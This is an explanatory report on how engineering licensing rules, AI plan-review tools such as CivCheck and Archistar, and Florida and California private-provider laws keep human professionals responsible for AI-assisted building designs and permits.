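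Utah relies more on review. An engineer there may seal plans prepared by another licensed engineer, an architect, or someone exempt under the licensing law, after thoroughly reviewing them for compliance with the law and professional standards and making any necessary corrections. This is closer to what the workshop's engineer did in those three days, but the statute is about plans that people prepare, and software is neither a licensed professional nor an exempt person.

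On a literal reading, whether a Utah engineer can seal AI-generated drawings oddly depends on who used the tool. If an exempt person gets the workshop's drawings from an AI tool and brings them to the engineer, the engineer can arguably seal them after a thorough review. An engineer who gets the same drawings directly from the tool has to argue that they "personally prepared" them, or that the software was a drafter under their supervision. In Idaho, an engineer generally could not seal the exempt person's drawings even after a thorough review.

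The strict rule is useful because finished drawings show the choices made but not the alternatives rejected. A reviewer can check that a column is strong enough but may never wonder whether moving it 2 metres would have avoided soft ground. An engineer who helped lay out the columns is more likely to have considered that.

Still, the timing of an engineer's involvement is a poor guide to how well they understand an AI design. An engineer could watch the software run for all ten minutes and learn nothing, or start from the finished drawings and rework every important decision. When drawings took weeks to prepare, an engineer who was present usually learned a good deal about the design, but presence is a much weaker sign of understanding now. A public infrastructure owner told the ACEC Research Institute that what mattered was a correct answer, whether or not the engineer had used AI. Licensing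 officials in the same interviews insisted on meaningful involvement throughout the work, and their view is the one that counts in a disciplinary case.

Florida and California let the engineer review and approve engineering decisions, provided this happens before anyone implements them. A review of the finished drawings is early enough if implementing a decision means building the floor. But if it means using the decision in the rest of the design, the engineer must review the column layout before the software sizes the first beam. In *Regulation in the AI Era*, Raybon (2025), the executive director of Florida's board, asks whether an engineer can truly "review and approve" something that an algorithm produced. She warns that stamping without meaningful oversight is a legal and ethical risk, but she doesn't say how much oversight would be meaningful.

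Hawaii's definition of supervision is a better fit. *Notice Regarding "Plan Stamping" & Consumer Resources* (2025), from the Hawaii Board of Professional Engineers, Architects, Surveyors, and Landscape Architects, describes two ways a licensee can supervise. The licensee can directly control the work and have detailed professional knowledge of it, or can substantially redraft, redraw, redesign or recalculate the plans and take responsibility for them. An engineer who receives a complete AI design could meet the second condition by recalculating the structure. Florida has a comparable rule for an engineer who takes over another engineer's sealed work. The successor need not redraw the plans, but must have documents showing that they "rethought and reworked the entire design process".

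Neither rule was written for AI, and Florida's applies only when another engineer has already sealed the work. But they suggest it is reasonable to expect an engineer who takes on work already prepared to redo the reasoning behind the drawings, even if the drawings can stay as they are.

A cautious engineer can avoid much of the argument by breaking the work into stages. The engineer sets the loads and design criteria in writing, has the software propose several framing layouts, and chooses one before letting the software size the members. This is somewhat slower, but it gives the engineer a chance to change or reject work in progress, which the stricter states require.

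### Reproducing the work without AI

*Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), from North Carolina's Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, states that an engineer who uses AI must control all the data inputs and be able to reproduce the output "independently from any AI program". Most definitions of responsible charge lack this test. Evans writes more bluntly in the slides for licensees that the work "must be reproducible without AI".

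If the board means an identical output, hardly anyone could comply. An engineer can't be expected to recreate by hand a framing scheme that the model may not produce twice, and no one can retrace by hand the billions of operations behind a large model's answer.

More plausibly, the engineer must be able to reach an adequate design by conventional means. The workshop's engineer can certainly do that, because people designed two-storey buildings long before AI. The guidelines also rule out only AI programs, so the engineer may use ordinary structural analysis software. Being able to reproduce the work doesn't mean reproducing it every time, which would cancel most of the benefit of using AI. The guidelines say elsewhere that the engineer should be able to reproduce results "if necessary".

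Optimized designs are harder to reproduce by hand. Suppose a program searches for the lightest roof truss with 20 groups of members, where each group can use any of 30 steel sections. There are about 3.5 × 10²⁹ combinations, and even the program tests only a tiny fraction of them. The engineer couldn't repeat that search by hand and might never find the same truss.

Checking the truss is far easier than optimizing it. The engineer can put the chosen sections into a conventional analysis, apply the loads and see whether every member is strong and stiff enough. This confirms that the truss is safe under those loads, but not that it is the lightest possible. That is normally enough for a seal, since a slightly heavy truss costs the owner more money but is still safe. However, the engineer should also add their own load cases. An optimizer removes steel that isn't required to carry the entered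 loads, so a snowdrift left out of the inputs may form on a part of the roof with no spare strength.

The requirement causes the most trouble when the AI output is a prediction. Suppose a model trained on thousands of wind tunnel tests estimates the wind pressure on an unusually shaped roof. To get the same figure independently, the engineer might need a new wind tunnel test, which would leave little reason to use the model. The engineer could instead compare the estimate with the pressures in the building code, but those may be cruder. A strict reading of the requirement would discourage engineers from using AI where it improves on conventional methods.

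The board's rule works best as a test of competence. An engineer who could not have designed the workshop's frame without AI is in the same position as the chemical engineer with the CD-ROM, and shouldn't seal the design. As a test of individual outputs, the rule would be more workable if it only required the engineer to verify each one independently, which is roughly what NCEES asks for in its position statement on AI.

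### Checking one beam

An engineer can independently check an AI tool's result with a hand calculation. For example, a beam might span 8 metres, rest simply on a support at each end, and carry an even load of 20 kilonewtons per metre (kN/m), roughly the weight of 2 tonnes on every metre. Its maximum bending moment is wL²/8, where w is the load per metre and L is the span, which gives 20 × 8² ÷ 8 = 160 kN·m. If the AI tool's report gives 40 kN·m, an engineer with a pocket calculator can find the disagreement in under a minute.

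The size of the gap suggests that the tool used half the actual span, because bending moment rises with the square of the span, so half the span gives a quarter of the moment. With a span of 4 metres, the formula gives 20 × 4² ÷ 8 = 40 kN·m, the figure in the report. The tool may have read a grid line or a partition at the middle of the beam as a support.

A beam just strong enough for 40 kN·m would have a quarter of the strength it needs, and its stiffness would fall even further short. Sag under a given load per metre rises with the fourth power of the span, so the beam would sag 16 times as much at 8 metres as at 4. The permitted sag is a fixed fraction of the span, so it only doubles. A beam that just met the limit at 4 metres would therefore sag by eight times the permitted amount at 8.

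The calculation shows only that the engineer and the tool analyzed different beams, so the engineer still has to look at the drawings before correcting the report. If there is a column under the middle of the beam, and the beam runs over it without a break, then the largest moment is at the column and equals 40 kN·m, and the tool was right.

For the check to work, the engineer must also take the span from the architect's drawing. An engineer who copies 4 metres from the tool's input sheet will get 40 kN·m and wrongly conclude that the report is correct. The same applies to the load: if the engineer accepts a wrong load from the tool, the result of 160 kN·m will be wrong for the actual building even though the arithmetic is correct.

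Even with the right span and load, the check would miss other errors. The formula covers only bending under an even load, so it wouldn't reveal a beam that could twist sideways, a weak bolted connection at the end, or a heavy machine standing at midspan. Small mistakes would also be hard to catch. If the tool left out the beam's own weight of, say, 0.6 kN/m, the moment would be about 3% too low, and many engineers would attribute that to rounding. A calculation also can't reveal what is missing from the page, so correct beam checks would not have exposed Engineer A's missing safety features.

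If one of a floor's 40 beams has the wrong span, an engineer who checks 10 at random has a 25% chance of finding it. Sampling works much better when fixed-rule software has a faulty rule, because the same fault will probably appear in many beams. A generative tool can misread a single drawing and get the other 39 right. The engineer does better to check the beams with the longest spans and heaviest loads than to pick at random, and to compare every span in the tool's input with the drawings, which takes less time than recalculating every bending moment.

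The ACEC Research Institute expects this kind of review to get harder as AI improves, because engineers will have fewer obvious errors to notice and more subtle ones to find. An engineer can easily catch a calculated moment that is wrong by a factor of four. Experiments can measure how often reviewers catch subtler errors.

Since 1993, Florida has held engineers responsible for the results of any software they use. When a specialist engineer there designs part of a project, such as the roof trusses, computer printouts can replace manual calculations only if they come with the design assumptions and clearly identified inputs and outputs. If a printout lists "span: 4 m" beside the bending moment, a reviewer can spot a wrong span without doing any arithmetic.

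### When to narrow a certification or refuse it

Suppose the engineer has now recalculated the workshop's frame and is satisfied with it. The same software run produced a ventilation design, which the engineer is not competent to judge. The owner's lender asks for a signed certification that "the complete AI-assisted design" meets the building code.

FBPE's rules cover this situation without mentioning AI. Like Alabama's, they require the engineer to narrow an overly broad certification or decline to sign it. An engineer who signs anyway can be disciplined. Here the engineer could offer to certify only the frame. If the lender insists on the original wording, the engineer has to refuse, even if the software's vendor is sure about the ventilation.

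An engineer who lacks responsible charge over the frame can't make up for it with narrower wording. If they had only glanced at the structural drawings, a statement that "the structure appears to comply" would still cover work they hadn't supervised. Florida lets an engineer show an element on a drawing for information only, with a clear note that the engineer takes no responsibility for it. The engineer could show the ventilation ducts this way, but another licensed engineer would have to take charge of the ventilation before anyone could seal a design for it.

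## How building departments use AI while an official decides

A building department can give software much of the routine work of plan review and still leave the permit decision to an official. Many American cities have started doing this, mainly to shorten the wait for housing permits. Two of the best-known tools are CivCheck, which the permitting software company Clariti acquired in 2025, and Archistar, from a Sydney company of the same name. Both compare an applicant's drawings with local rules. CivCheck said it was working with more than 20 cities, at stages from pilots to full use, according to Stateline's *Cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting*.

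Most of these tools accept only housing so far, which means the workshop wouldn't qualify. Suppose instead that its owner wants to build a one-bedroom cottage behind their house.

### From upload to permit

The designer uploads the drawings as PDF files and answers questions about the project, which determine the rules the software applies. In Los Angeles County, for example, someone rebuilding after a fire must say whether the new house is "like-for-like". If it is, Archistar checks whether its height and footprint exceed the old house's by more than 10%, according to slides in LA County's *Rebuilding Together Using AI-Assisted Plan Check* (2026). A wrong answer makes the software check the drawings against the wrong rules.

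The software then looks for missing documents and details. Seattle tested CivCheck on past and current applications in 2025, and the City of Seattle's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report* lists 34 of these completeness checks, ranging from a geotechnical report to the north arrow on a floor plan. The software can flag a document as missing when the project doesn't need it. CivCheck flagged four applications for lacking a survey of the ground's contours that city staff had waived. One of the sites had steep slopes, but all the work was inside an existing basement. This small waiver required a conversation with the city's geotechnical team.

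Next, the software extracts dimensions and other facts from the drawings. CivCheck uses AI for this step and then applies fixed rules to the results, so it can wrongly pass a design if the AI misreads a drawing. For example, the model code for American houses generally requires a bedroom to have an escape window with a clear opening of at least 5.7 square feet. If the cottage's drawings show a sliding window 3 feet wide and 3 feet high, software that treats those dimensions as the clear opening will calculate 9 square feet and pass the window. But only half of a sliding window opens, so the real opening is at most 4.5 square feet and the window doesn't meet the code.

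Even when the software has the right dimensions, it may compare them with an old rule. If a city increases the required distance between a cottage and the property line from 3 feet to 5, the software will pass a cottage that is 4 feet away until someone updates the rule. The City of Austin's *Residential Plan Review Pre-Check Tool* explains that the city's contract with Archistar includes regular updates for changes in the local code. Somebody at the city still has to confirm that each update is correct. The software also can't report a violation of a rule that nobody has entered.

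The software then reports a pass or a fail for each rule. The designer can correct the drawings and check them again before applying, and a reviewer who receives the report can use the failures as draft comments. Some of those comments will be wrong. Architects don't copy the whole code onto their drawings, and one in Seattle worried about projects that "self-evidently comply" but fail because the software can't find the evidence. The designer then has to add a note that no human reviewer would have needed.

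A city reviewer decides which of the software's comments to keep. Seattle's reviewers could approve an item, mark it as needing correction, or send feedback that the software was wrong. Rejecting a bad comment is fairly easy because it is on the screen, but to add a missing one, the reviewer has to find the violation in the drawings without a prompt.

The building official, or a deputy, then issues or refuses the permit, usually relying on what the reviewers found. If the approved plans include the illegal window, the builder may well install it, and inspectors may miss it because they mainly compare the work with those plans. An alert inspector might still notice that the window is too small to climb through. The official could then revoke the permit, but the owner may have paid for the wall by then.

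### What the tools check in each city

Honolulu gives its software, CivCheck, the most power over applicants. Since September 1, 2026, the city has rejected applications for most houses, duplexes and accessory units that haven't been through CivCheck. The Honolulu Department of Planning and Permitting announced the rule in *DPP to require CivCheck for eligible residential projects beginning Sept. 1*. The software watermarks plans that complete the process and issues an ID number, which the applicant needs for the official submission. City reviewers and other agencies then do the official review, and the city warns that finishing CivCheck doesn't guarantee a permit.

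CivCheck therefore can't approve the cottage in Honolulu, but it can keep the application from reaching an official who can. The department's *Getting Started With CivCheck* says applicants can add comments for city reviewers, but tells them to submit only once the application meets all of CivCheck's requirements. If the software wrongly fails an unusual design, the owner could be unable to proceed even though no official has refused a permit. Stakeholders in Seattle raised the same concern and wanted the tool to be optional.

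In March 2026, Denver's council approved a five-year contract for CivCheck worth about $4.6 million. The Denver Gazette's *Denver approves $4.6 million AI-powered permit review contract* reports a vote of 10 to 1, with council member Flor Alvidrez objecting over the system's reliability. The software fills in parts of the application from the uploaded documents, and applicants can override its entries, according to Route Fifty's *Denver launches AI platform to boost permitting efficiency and housing development* (2026). Staff receive an AI-generated report with each application. Clariti's *City of Denver Selects CivCheck to Improve Permitting Efficiency* states that final approvals and code interpretations stay with the city's licensed professionals and other experts.

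The city and county of Los Angeles use Archistar's software to check plans to rebuild homes that burned in the fires of January 2025. It checks them against zoning rules and some building code rules, such as those on room sizes, stairs, smoke alarms and wildfire protection. The applicant includes the software's report in the permit application, and public planners and engineers review the plans. LA County tells applicants that a report may take up to 10 business days, perhaps partly because people are involved before it reaches the county. Gordon writes on Archistar's website that the company's own architecture, code and technology experts manage the process. They may catch some misread drawings, but they work for the vendor and have no authority to approve anything.

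Austin uses Archistar more narrowly, to check zoning for new buildings of one to three homes. The city describes its version as a rules-based engine with no generative AI, and staff make the final decision. Archistar wrote in its slides for the Los Angeles workshops that some cities let its software approve plans without technical review, but Los Angeles and Austin don't.

None of these deployments does much to check whether a building will stand up. In Los Angeles County, Archistar doesn't cover structural plans and calculations, energy documents, or mechanical, electrical and plumbing plans. Seattle tried 67 checks of compliance with zoning and building codes, but the city classed only two of them, general design criteria and foundation drainage, as structural. Structural reviewers there were also more sceptical than their colleagues that AI could assess complex engineering. If the workshop's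 engineer had sized the floor for offices instead of storage, neither tool as set up in these places would have recalculated the beams, so the public would still depend on the engineer's seal and a human structural review.

Toronto offers a similar check for small residential projects, also through CivCheck. The city calls it "limited, advisory" and applies it to some requirements of the Ontario Building Code and some zoning rules. Under Ontario law, a municipality's chief building official issues the permit. The official must issue it unless the building would break the code or another applicable law, or one of a few other grounds for refusal applies. Because the official has little room to refuse a compliant project, it is especially important to establish whether the project complies.

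Singapore has tackled the problem of misread drawings by changing what applicants submit. Its government platform, CORENET X, takes three-dimensional building models in a standard format, so software can use a window's width directly as a number, though the designer can still enter the wrong one. A registered architect or professional engineer, known as a qualified person, submits the building plans, and the Commissioner of Building Control decides whether to approve them. Although its software has better data, Singapore keeps the same two human authorities over a design as an American city does.

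### What Seattle measured

Seattle has published the most useful accuracy figures. To test the completeness checks, CivCheck's employees ran the company's software on 29 applications that city staff had already screened. Staff had recorded 90 reasons for rejecting them. The software found 48 of these and missed seven that it should have caught. The other 35 were outside the 34 checks in the test.

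The city reports this as 87% accuracy (48 of 55), which is a fair measure of how well the checks worked. But an applicant who fixed everything the software found would have removed only 48 of 90 problems, or 53%, leaving 42 in the application when a person opened it.

To test CivCheck's compliance checks, city reviewers reviewed 57 applications as usual before looking at its results, so the software couldn't influence what they noticed the first time. CivCheck's results matched their final decisions 91.7% of the time. In 1.9% of cases it flagged something the reviewer approved, and in 6.4% it passed something the reviewer wanted corrected.

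The missed corrections matter most for safety. If the percentages apply to all 1,262 checks in the test, the software missed about 81 corrections, or 1.4 per application. Seattle's report doesn't include the number of checks that should have failed, so the share of real violations the software caught can't be calculated. The 92% overall accuracy doesn't settle this, because accuracy can be high just from most parts of most plans complying. The software would have missed about 16% of violations if 500 checks should have failed, and about 32% if 250 should have.

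The result may also slightly overstate the software's performance. Reviewers gave feedback on only 86 checks, and the city took their silence on the other 1,176 as agreement, though some reviewers may have been too busy to open every item. CivCheck also adjusted its rules during the test to match the reviewers' interpretations. This is sensible preparation for real use, but the software might do worse with reviewers it hadn't been adjusted to.

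Seattle's time savings are estimates from a model, since no applicant used the software to get a permit. Applications like those in the test took a median of 54.5 days to pass the completeness stage. The city calculated that this would fall to 29 days if applicants fixed everything the pilot version caught, and to 8 days if the software covered every completeness check. The report's headline saving of up to 46 days assumes that full coverage, which the city hasn't achieved. For the later plan review, the city estimated that the median would fall from 161 days to 146 with limited coverage, or to 117 if the software could remove an entire round of review.

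### Why Seattle held back

Seattle still hadn't fully adopted CivCheck by June 2026, despite these encouraging results. The City of Seattle's *Can AI speed construction permitting in Seattle?* (2026) explains that coverage matters as much as accuracy. Each round of review adds a month or more. If an application has ten faults and the software catches nine, the city still has to send it back for the tenth, and the applicant may wait as long as before.

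Plan review is even harder to shorten because about six teams work on an application in parallel. If the drainage team takes longest, a faster zoning review doesn't get the permit issued any sooner. The software would have to speed up whichever team is slowest in each round.

Covering every requirement is difficult because Seattle's codes contain thousands, and some are too complex or ambiguous to turn into fixed rules. Staff sometimes struggled even to define which projects needed which documents. The city could simplify some of its rules, and it plans to clarify them, but many exist to protect people's lives.

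Before another pilot, CivCheck would need to pass a new security review and the city's updated AI review, and the city would need a product manager to run the project. The 2026 budget had money for another pilot but not for full deployment, and in June the city was still exploring funding and logistical support. It recommended an optional pilot limited to completeness checks. This seems a sensible place to start, because overlooking a problem with a north arrow is much less dangerous than overlooking one with a fire wall.

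### What Honolulu's figures count

Honolulu reports larger savings, and its figures come from real permits, but they are harder to interpret. According to the city's guide to CivCheck, applications prepared with the software took an average of 32.5 days to reach a permit decision, compared with 73 days for others. Corrections fell from 23.5 per permit to 7.7. City officials also told Stateline that the average number of review rounds fell from 3.4 to 1.4.

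The 32.5-day figure came from a selected group of about two dozen projects, according to Civil Beat, a Honolulu news organization that could not verify the city's analysis. Applicants could choose at that time whether to use CivCheck. Careful designers may have been more likely to try it, and their applications might have done better anyway.

The official count also starts only after an application leaves CivCheck. The city advises designers to begin there a few weeks before they plan to submit, because corrections take time. If the cottage spends 21 days in CivCheck and then 32.5 in official review, the owner waits 53.5 days. That is still shorter than 73 days, but it saves about 20 days instead of 40. Fixing drawings at home is probably less frustrating than waiting in a queue, but it still delays the cottage.

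Honolulu has also claimed that AI cut residential review times by 70%. This figure measures the time spent working on each plan rather than how long applicants wait. Clariti describes a fall from about 60–90 minutes per plan to 20–30. GeekWire reported that CivCheck's co-founder, Dheekshita Kumar, put the new time in the same pilot at under 15 minutes. That would be a cut of at least 75%, so the two accounts don't quite match. Austin's claim that Archistar halves review time covers only staff time on zoning in preliminary tests.

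Civil Beat used city data, which covers far more permits, to calculate that the median wait for a new building permit was 2.5 months between August 2025 and April 2026, down from four months in the same period a year earlier. But Honolulu had replaced its permitting system in August 2025 and, in many cases, stopped counting the time spent on initial screening. CivCheck had only about 130 registered users, while the new system was processing more than 17,000 permits, so CivCheck can't explain much of the improvement. Applicants for commercial permits couldn't use CivCheck, and their waits got longer.

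Faster processing hasn't cleared the backlog either. In September, *Honolulu building permit backlog grows despite AI processing tools* (Caires, 2026) reported that applications had risen by 34% since the new system launched. The backlog might have grown more without the software, but the figures don't show whether it would have.

Denver has no results yet, but it wants 80% of applications to pass the first round. Officials have given two figures for the current share, roughly 30% and 37%. Denver7 notes that the 37% figure covers 2025 and predates the city's new permitting office. Denver had already cut the time it holds applications for houses and duplexes by about 45% since 2023, before it had CivCheck, so any further improvement will be hard to credit to the software alone.

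### When a recommendation becomes the decision

In each of these American cities, a person with authority makes the decision, but that person may have looked only at what the software flagged. If a reviewer opens the report on the cottage, deals with three failures and recommends approval, the software has in effect decided everything else, though nobody delegated that power to it. The permit looks the same as one issued after a full review.

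Seattle's staff warned in a focus group that reviewers might concentrate on the listed items and that applicants might mistake the list for the whole code. In the city's completeness test, a screener who looked only at CivCheck's flags would have missed 42 of the 90 problems that staff had found. Many of the 42 were paperwork problems, and a later reviewer might have caught the rest, but looking only at the flags during plan review could let through an illegal escape window.

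Staff shortages make the habit more tempting. Honolulu's permitting department had 76 vacancies among 365 positions when Civil Beat examined it. Its new system lets staff skip some review stages, less than five years after a bribery scandal in the department. Denver's planning department cut 59 budgeted positions for 2026, leaving 251, according to PYMNTS's *AI Tackles the Paperwork Problem Blocking America's Housing Permits*. Denver has promised to decide on permits within 180 days and refund up to $10,000 in fees if it is late. The city therefore loses money immediately when a permit is late, but a violation its reviewers miss may go undiscovered for years.

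Dawn Takeuchi Apuna, who directs Honolulu's department, told StateScoop that the software highlights the parts of a plan the department focuses on and gives new staff a consistent way to work through it. That could be good training, but new reviewers may also be most at risk, because someone who has always worked from the highlights may never learn to notice what the software leaves out.

Clariti's co-chief executive, Cyrus Symoom, told Stateline that CivCheck is only a fact-checker and that planners have to catch its mistakes. Planners do have that authority, but they can use it only if they have time to read beyond the software's report. One Seattle reviewer expected the software to handle common minor corrections, leaving more time for complicated code issues. This could well happen if a department keeps the hours it saves for harder cases, but not if it uses them to cut jobs or process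 more applications.

It also matters how the work is saved. If a designer fixes a missing smoke alarm before applying, the city avoids a round of corrections without reviewing the plans any less carefully. But if a reviewer spends 20 minutes on a plan instead of 60, the plan may be cleaner or the reviewer may have read less of it. Honolulu's drop from 23.5 corrections to 7.7 is ambiguous in the same way, since it could reflect better plans or less careful review.

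Once the software is in use, a department could repeat part of Seattle's method by picking one application in 20 at random and having a second reviewer check it in full without seeing the software's report. If the second reviewer keeps finding violations that the first one missed, the first is probably relying too much on the software's flags.

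## When a private professional's signature replaces the official's review

If a Florida owner hires a private provider to review plans, the building department can't have its own staff repeat the review to see what the provider missed. Private providers are licensed engineers, architects or building code administrators, and since 2002 owners have been able to pay them to review plans or inspect construction in the department's place. The department still issues the permit, but its official now has very little power to question whether the plans meet the building code. For some small jobs, the provider may use software to decide whether they do.

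The current rules, in Florida Statutes' *Alternative plans review and inspection* (2026), reflect two recent changes. In 2025, House Bill 683 allowed private providers to use automated plan review software for single-trade jobs, which involve one construction trade such as plumbing or electrical work. Until then, the law did not specify whether they could use it, as legislative staff explained in the Florida House of Representatives' *Construction Regulations* (2025). Single-trade jobs include replacing windows, rewiring a house and installing solar panels, but not putting up a whole new building like the workshop.

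Until July 1, 2026, an official who received a private provider's paperwork could still refuse the permit by listing the features of the plans that broke the code. House Bill 803, enacted as the Florida Legislature's *Chapter 2026-63* (2026), removed that step from the general procedure. The official may not review plans that a private provider has found compliant, except on matters outside the building code, such as local ordinances and floodplain rules. The official may check the other forms only for completeness.

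### A water heater in December

Suppose a contractor is replacing the water heater in a single-family house. HB 803 exempts many jobs under $7,500 from permits, but not plumbing, electrical or gas work, so this job needs one. With the owner's written authorization, the contractor hires a private provider. The provider enters the job's details into a plan review program. After the program reports a pass, the provider signs an affidavit that the plans comply.

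The building department receives the application and the affidavit on Monday, December 7, 2026. For a single-trade job on a house or duplex, the official has five business days, from Tuesday, December 8 to Monday, December 14, to tell the applicant about any incomplete document. If the official sends no notice by then, the law treats the permit as approved, which is called a deemed approval, and the official must issue it on Tuesday, December 15.

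An unsigned affidavit would justify a notice because it is a gap in the paperwork, but a code violation, such as a gas heater with too little air for safe combustion, would not.

A notice pauses the official's five-day period. If the official sends one on Wednesday, December 9, three days are left. If the contractor then supplies the missing form on Friday, December 11, the official has those three days plus five more, until Wednesday, December 23. The second check can cover only the items in the first notice, so an official who overlooked another missing form on December 9 can't raise it later.

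Judging by the deadlines, the private route may save the owner little time, because HB 803 also gives a local government's own reviewers five business days to decide on a plumbing permit for an existing house if the work costs less than $15,000. The bigger difference is who checks that the heater complies with the code. A government reviewer has to decide this on the public route, but on the private route the department can let the five days pass without anyone in government deciding. The provider's oath may then be the only human judgement about compliance before the work starts.

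### What the provider swears

The provider swears, to the best of their "knowledge and belief", that the affiant (the person taking the oath) reviewed the plans and holds the right licence, and that the plans comply with the applicable codes. Neither bill added different wording for reviews done with software.

Suppose a provider's assistant uploads contractors' forms to a program, which passes 40 water heaters. The provider then signs 40 affidavits without opening any of the files. It isn't clear whether this counts as reviewing the plans.

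A provider who relies on the software has arguably still reviewed the plans. The statute lets a provider "use" the software when reviewing plans, so the result could be the provider's own review, just as a sum done on a calculator is the engineer's own sum. The permission would also achieve little if the provider had to repeat every check by hand. And the statute describes the software as the reviewer when it allows the permit application in these cases to contain "the information reviewed by the automated or software-based plans review system" instead of the plans.

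The oath requires a review by the affiant, who must be licensed, and a program can't hold a licence. The legislature rewrote much of the section in 2026 but did not let providers swear instead that an approved program had reviewed the plans. The permission to use software is still useful if the affiant has to look at the plans, because the software can take measurements and look up code requirements while the provider checks its inputs and results. The House staff analysis doesn't settle the matter, because it records only that providers may use software and carries a notice that it is not an official statement of legislative intent.

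The stricter reading seems better, mainly because people who swear that they reviewed something should have looked at it. The review need not be burdensome. The file for a water heater may be a page or two, and a provider could compare it with the program's report in a few minutes. A solar installation with a wiring diagram would take longer.

The phrase "knowledge and belief" protects the provider much more on the oath about compliance than on the oath about the review. If the program applied an outdated rule, the provider may have been honestly mistaken in swearing that the heater complied, but providers know whether they opened the file.

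The oath can also cover more than the software checked. A program qualifies if its makers designed it to check "one or more applicable codes", but the provider swears to compliance with all of them. For solar panels, a program might check the wiring against the National Electrical Code but not how the panels are fixed to the roof, which matters in a hurricane. A provider who relies on that check alone swears that the roof attachment complies, though neither the provider nor the program has checked it.

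Florida's engineering rules partly fill this gap. They make engineers responsible for the results of their software and require responsible charge of engineering work, so the engineers' board might discipline an engineer who signed files without reading them. Building code administrators can also be private providers, but they hold a different kind of licence.

### The puzzle of the sealed affidavit

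HB 803 left in place an older rule that is hard to reconcile with the new ones. That rule, subsection (12), applies when the private provider is an engineer or architect who puts a professional seal on the affidavit. Within 10 business days, the official must either issue the permit or send a notice identifying the plan features that violate the code, with the chapter and section for each. Yet subsection (8) bars the official from reviewing the plans for code compliance, which is the obvious way to find those features.

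The rule made sense before July 2026. The official then had 20 business days for most applications and could object on code grounds, so a seal halved the wait. HB 803 removed the 20-day procedure and gave the official 10 days for most applications, sealed or not. The drafters seem to have forgotten to update subsection (12).

A court would probably still try to give subsection (12) some effect. It could treat the subsection as a special rule that allows code review of sealed applications. But an engineer's seal would then expose plans to more scrutiny than an unsealed affidavit from a code administrator, which would be odd because the seal gives stronger assurance. Alternatively, the court could hold that subsection (12) sets out only what a notice must contain if the official lawfully learns of a violation, such as through a neighbor's complaint or the floodplain review. This reading fits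 the ban in subsection (8) better. It also fits the definition of an audit, which forbids officials to repeat a provider's review unless the section expressly authorizes it.

Subsection (17) lets an official who determines that plans break the code deny the permit or stop the work, but it includes a condition that the official find "an immediate threat to public safety and welfare". That condition may apply to both powers or only to stopping work. If it applies only to stopping work, an official who happened to learn of a violation that posed no such threat could still refuse the permit.

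For the water heater, the choice of subsection could change the permit deadline by a week. If the provider is an engineer who seals the affidavit and subsection (12) controls the timing, the 10 business days end on Monday, December 21, and a deemed permit must be issued on Tuesday, December 22. Under subsection (8), it must be issued on December 15. An engineer could perhaps avoid the dispute by signing the affidavit without sealing it, since the statute accepts an ordinary signature.

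Lake Park, Florida, tells owners in *HB 803 as it relates to PRIVATE PROVIDERS* that, after a signed and sealed affidavit, the department issues the permit without reviewing the plans again for code compliance.

### What could still catch a mistake

A provider may not review a building that they or their firm designed or built. This restriction doesn't cover software, so a solar installer could lay out the panels with one company's design program, and an independent provider could check them with the same company's review program. If both programs contain the same wrong rule, the review will miss the error. The owner or contractor also chooses and pays the provider, so a provider who fails a lot of plans may get less work.

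Providers must carry professional liability insurance of at least $1 million per occurrence and $2 million in total, or twice that if construction costs more than $5 million. The professional boards can discipline them. The owner or the owner's contractor must sign a statement that they have asked about the provider's competence and insurance. The form has no question about software, and few homeowners replacing a water heater would know what to ask.

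Audits are a limited safeguard because the auditor may not repeat the plan review. The auditor confirms only that the provider performed the services, completed the affidavit properly and recorded the required inspections. An audit can therefore find a missing signature, but it would not normally find a heater that the software should have rejected. The department must also give five business days' notice, and may not audit the same provider or firm more than four times a year unless a building poses an immediate threat. If each audit covered one job, four audits would cover 0.2% of the jobs at a firm that handles 2,000 a year.

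An audit might still help with the 40 unread files. The department could arguably ask for evidence that the provider opened each file, such as notes or an access log, because the auditor may confirm that the provider performed the review. That would test the first half of the oath without repeating the code check.

Inspection is the next chance to find a bad installation, and the provider may take the official's place here too, inspecting either in person or virtually. One person could therefore run the software, sign the affidavit and approve the finished heater over a video call. A careful inspector would still notice some things the software couldn't, such as a gas heater installed where the contractor had described an electric one.

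The official may inspect work that a provider has passed only if the official knows the provider skipped a required inspection and has first given the provider written notice of the facts. HB 803 also deleted the official's right to visit the site as often as necessary to verify that inspections were happening, though Lake Park's guide still lists it. Once the provider certifies finished work on a house, the official has two business days to issue the certificate of completion or report incomplete documents. If the official does neither, the law grants the certificate automatically.

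Officials can still stop work that poses an immediate threat, which the statute defines as a violation that could cause death, serious injury or significant property damage. Providers must report such conditions, and the local agency can revoke a permit if the construction breaks the code. These powers are useful once somebody has noticed the danger, but officials now have fewer ways to notice it themselves.

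### California's versions

Several California laws also let private professionals vouch for plans. None mentions software, and all leave the city more to do than Florida's law does.

| | Florida, section 553.791 | AB 253 (2025) | AB 671 (2025) | AB 2418 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Buildings generally; software for single-trade jobs | Housing with up to 10 units | Restaurant interiors, except fast food | Small business interiors, up to 49 occupants |
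| When applicants may use it | At any time | If the city takes, or expects to take, over 30 business days | At any time | After a similar delay, if the city can find no private checker to hire |
| May the designer sign? | No | No | Yes | No |
| City's role before the permit | Checks forms for completeness | Considers the private report | Approves or denies the application | Considers the private report |
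| If the city misses its deadline | Deemed approval | Deemed approval if the report finds compliance | Deemed approval | No deemed approval |
| Audits that review the plans | None | None required | At least 20% each week | At least 20% each year |

The *California Residential Private Permitting Review Act* (AB 253, California Legislature, 2025) treats private review as a remedy for delay. The reviewer must be an engineer or architect who is separately certified as a plans examiner. The reviewer states under penalty of perjury that they "performed the plan-checking function" and whether the plans comply. A reviewer who only ran a program would face much the same doubt as one in Florida. The city still has 10 business days to consider the report before it issues the permit.

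According to the City of San Diego's *AB 253*, city reviewers read the private professional's report and either comment or sign off, and city inspectors carry out every inspection. The city warns applicants that it may notice some problems only during construction, because its staff won't have reviewed the plans in detail. When it published that page, its expected review times for eligible projects were all within 30 business days, so few applicants may need the private route. From April 2027, cities must report how many residential permits private professionals reviewed, which should show how much applicants use the law elsewhere.

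AB 671, the California Legislature's *Accelerated restaurant building plan approval* (2025), relies more on the professional at the start and requires more checking afterwards. An engineer or architect with five years' relevant experience and $2 million in insurance certifies the plans, and the law does not bar them from certifying plans they drew themselves. The city must approve or deny the application within 20 business days. It must also randomly select at least 20% of each week's submissions and review those plans against the code.

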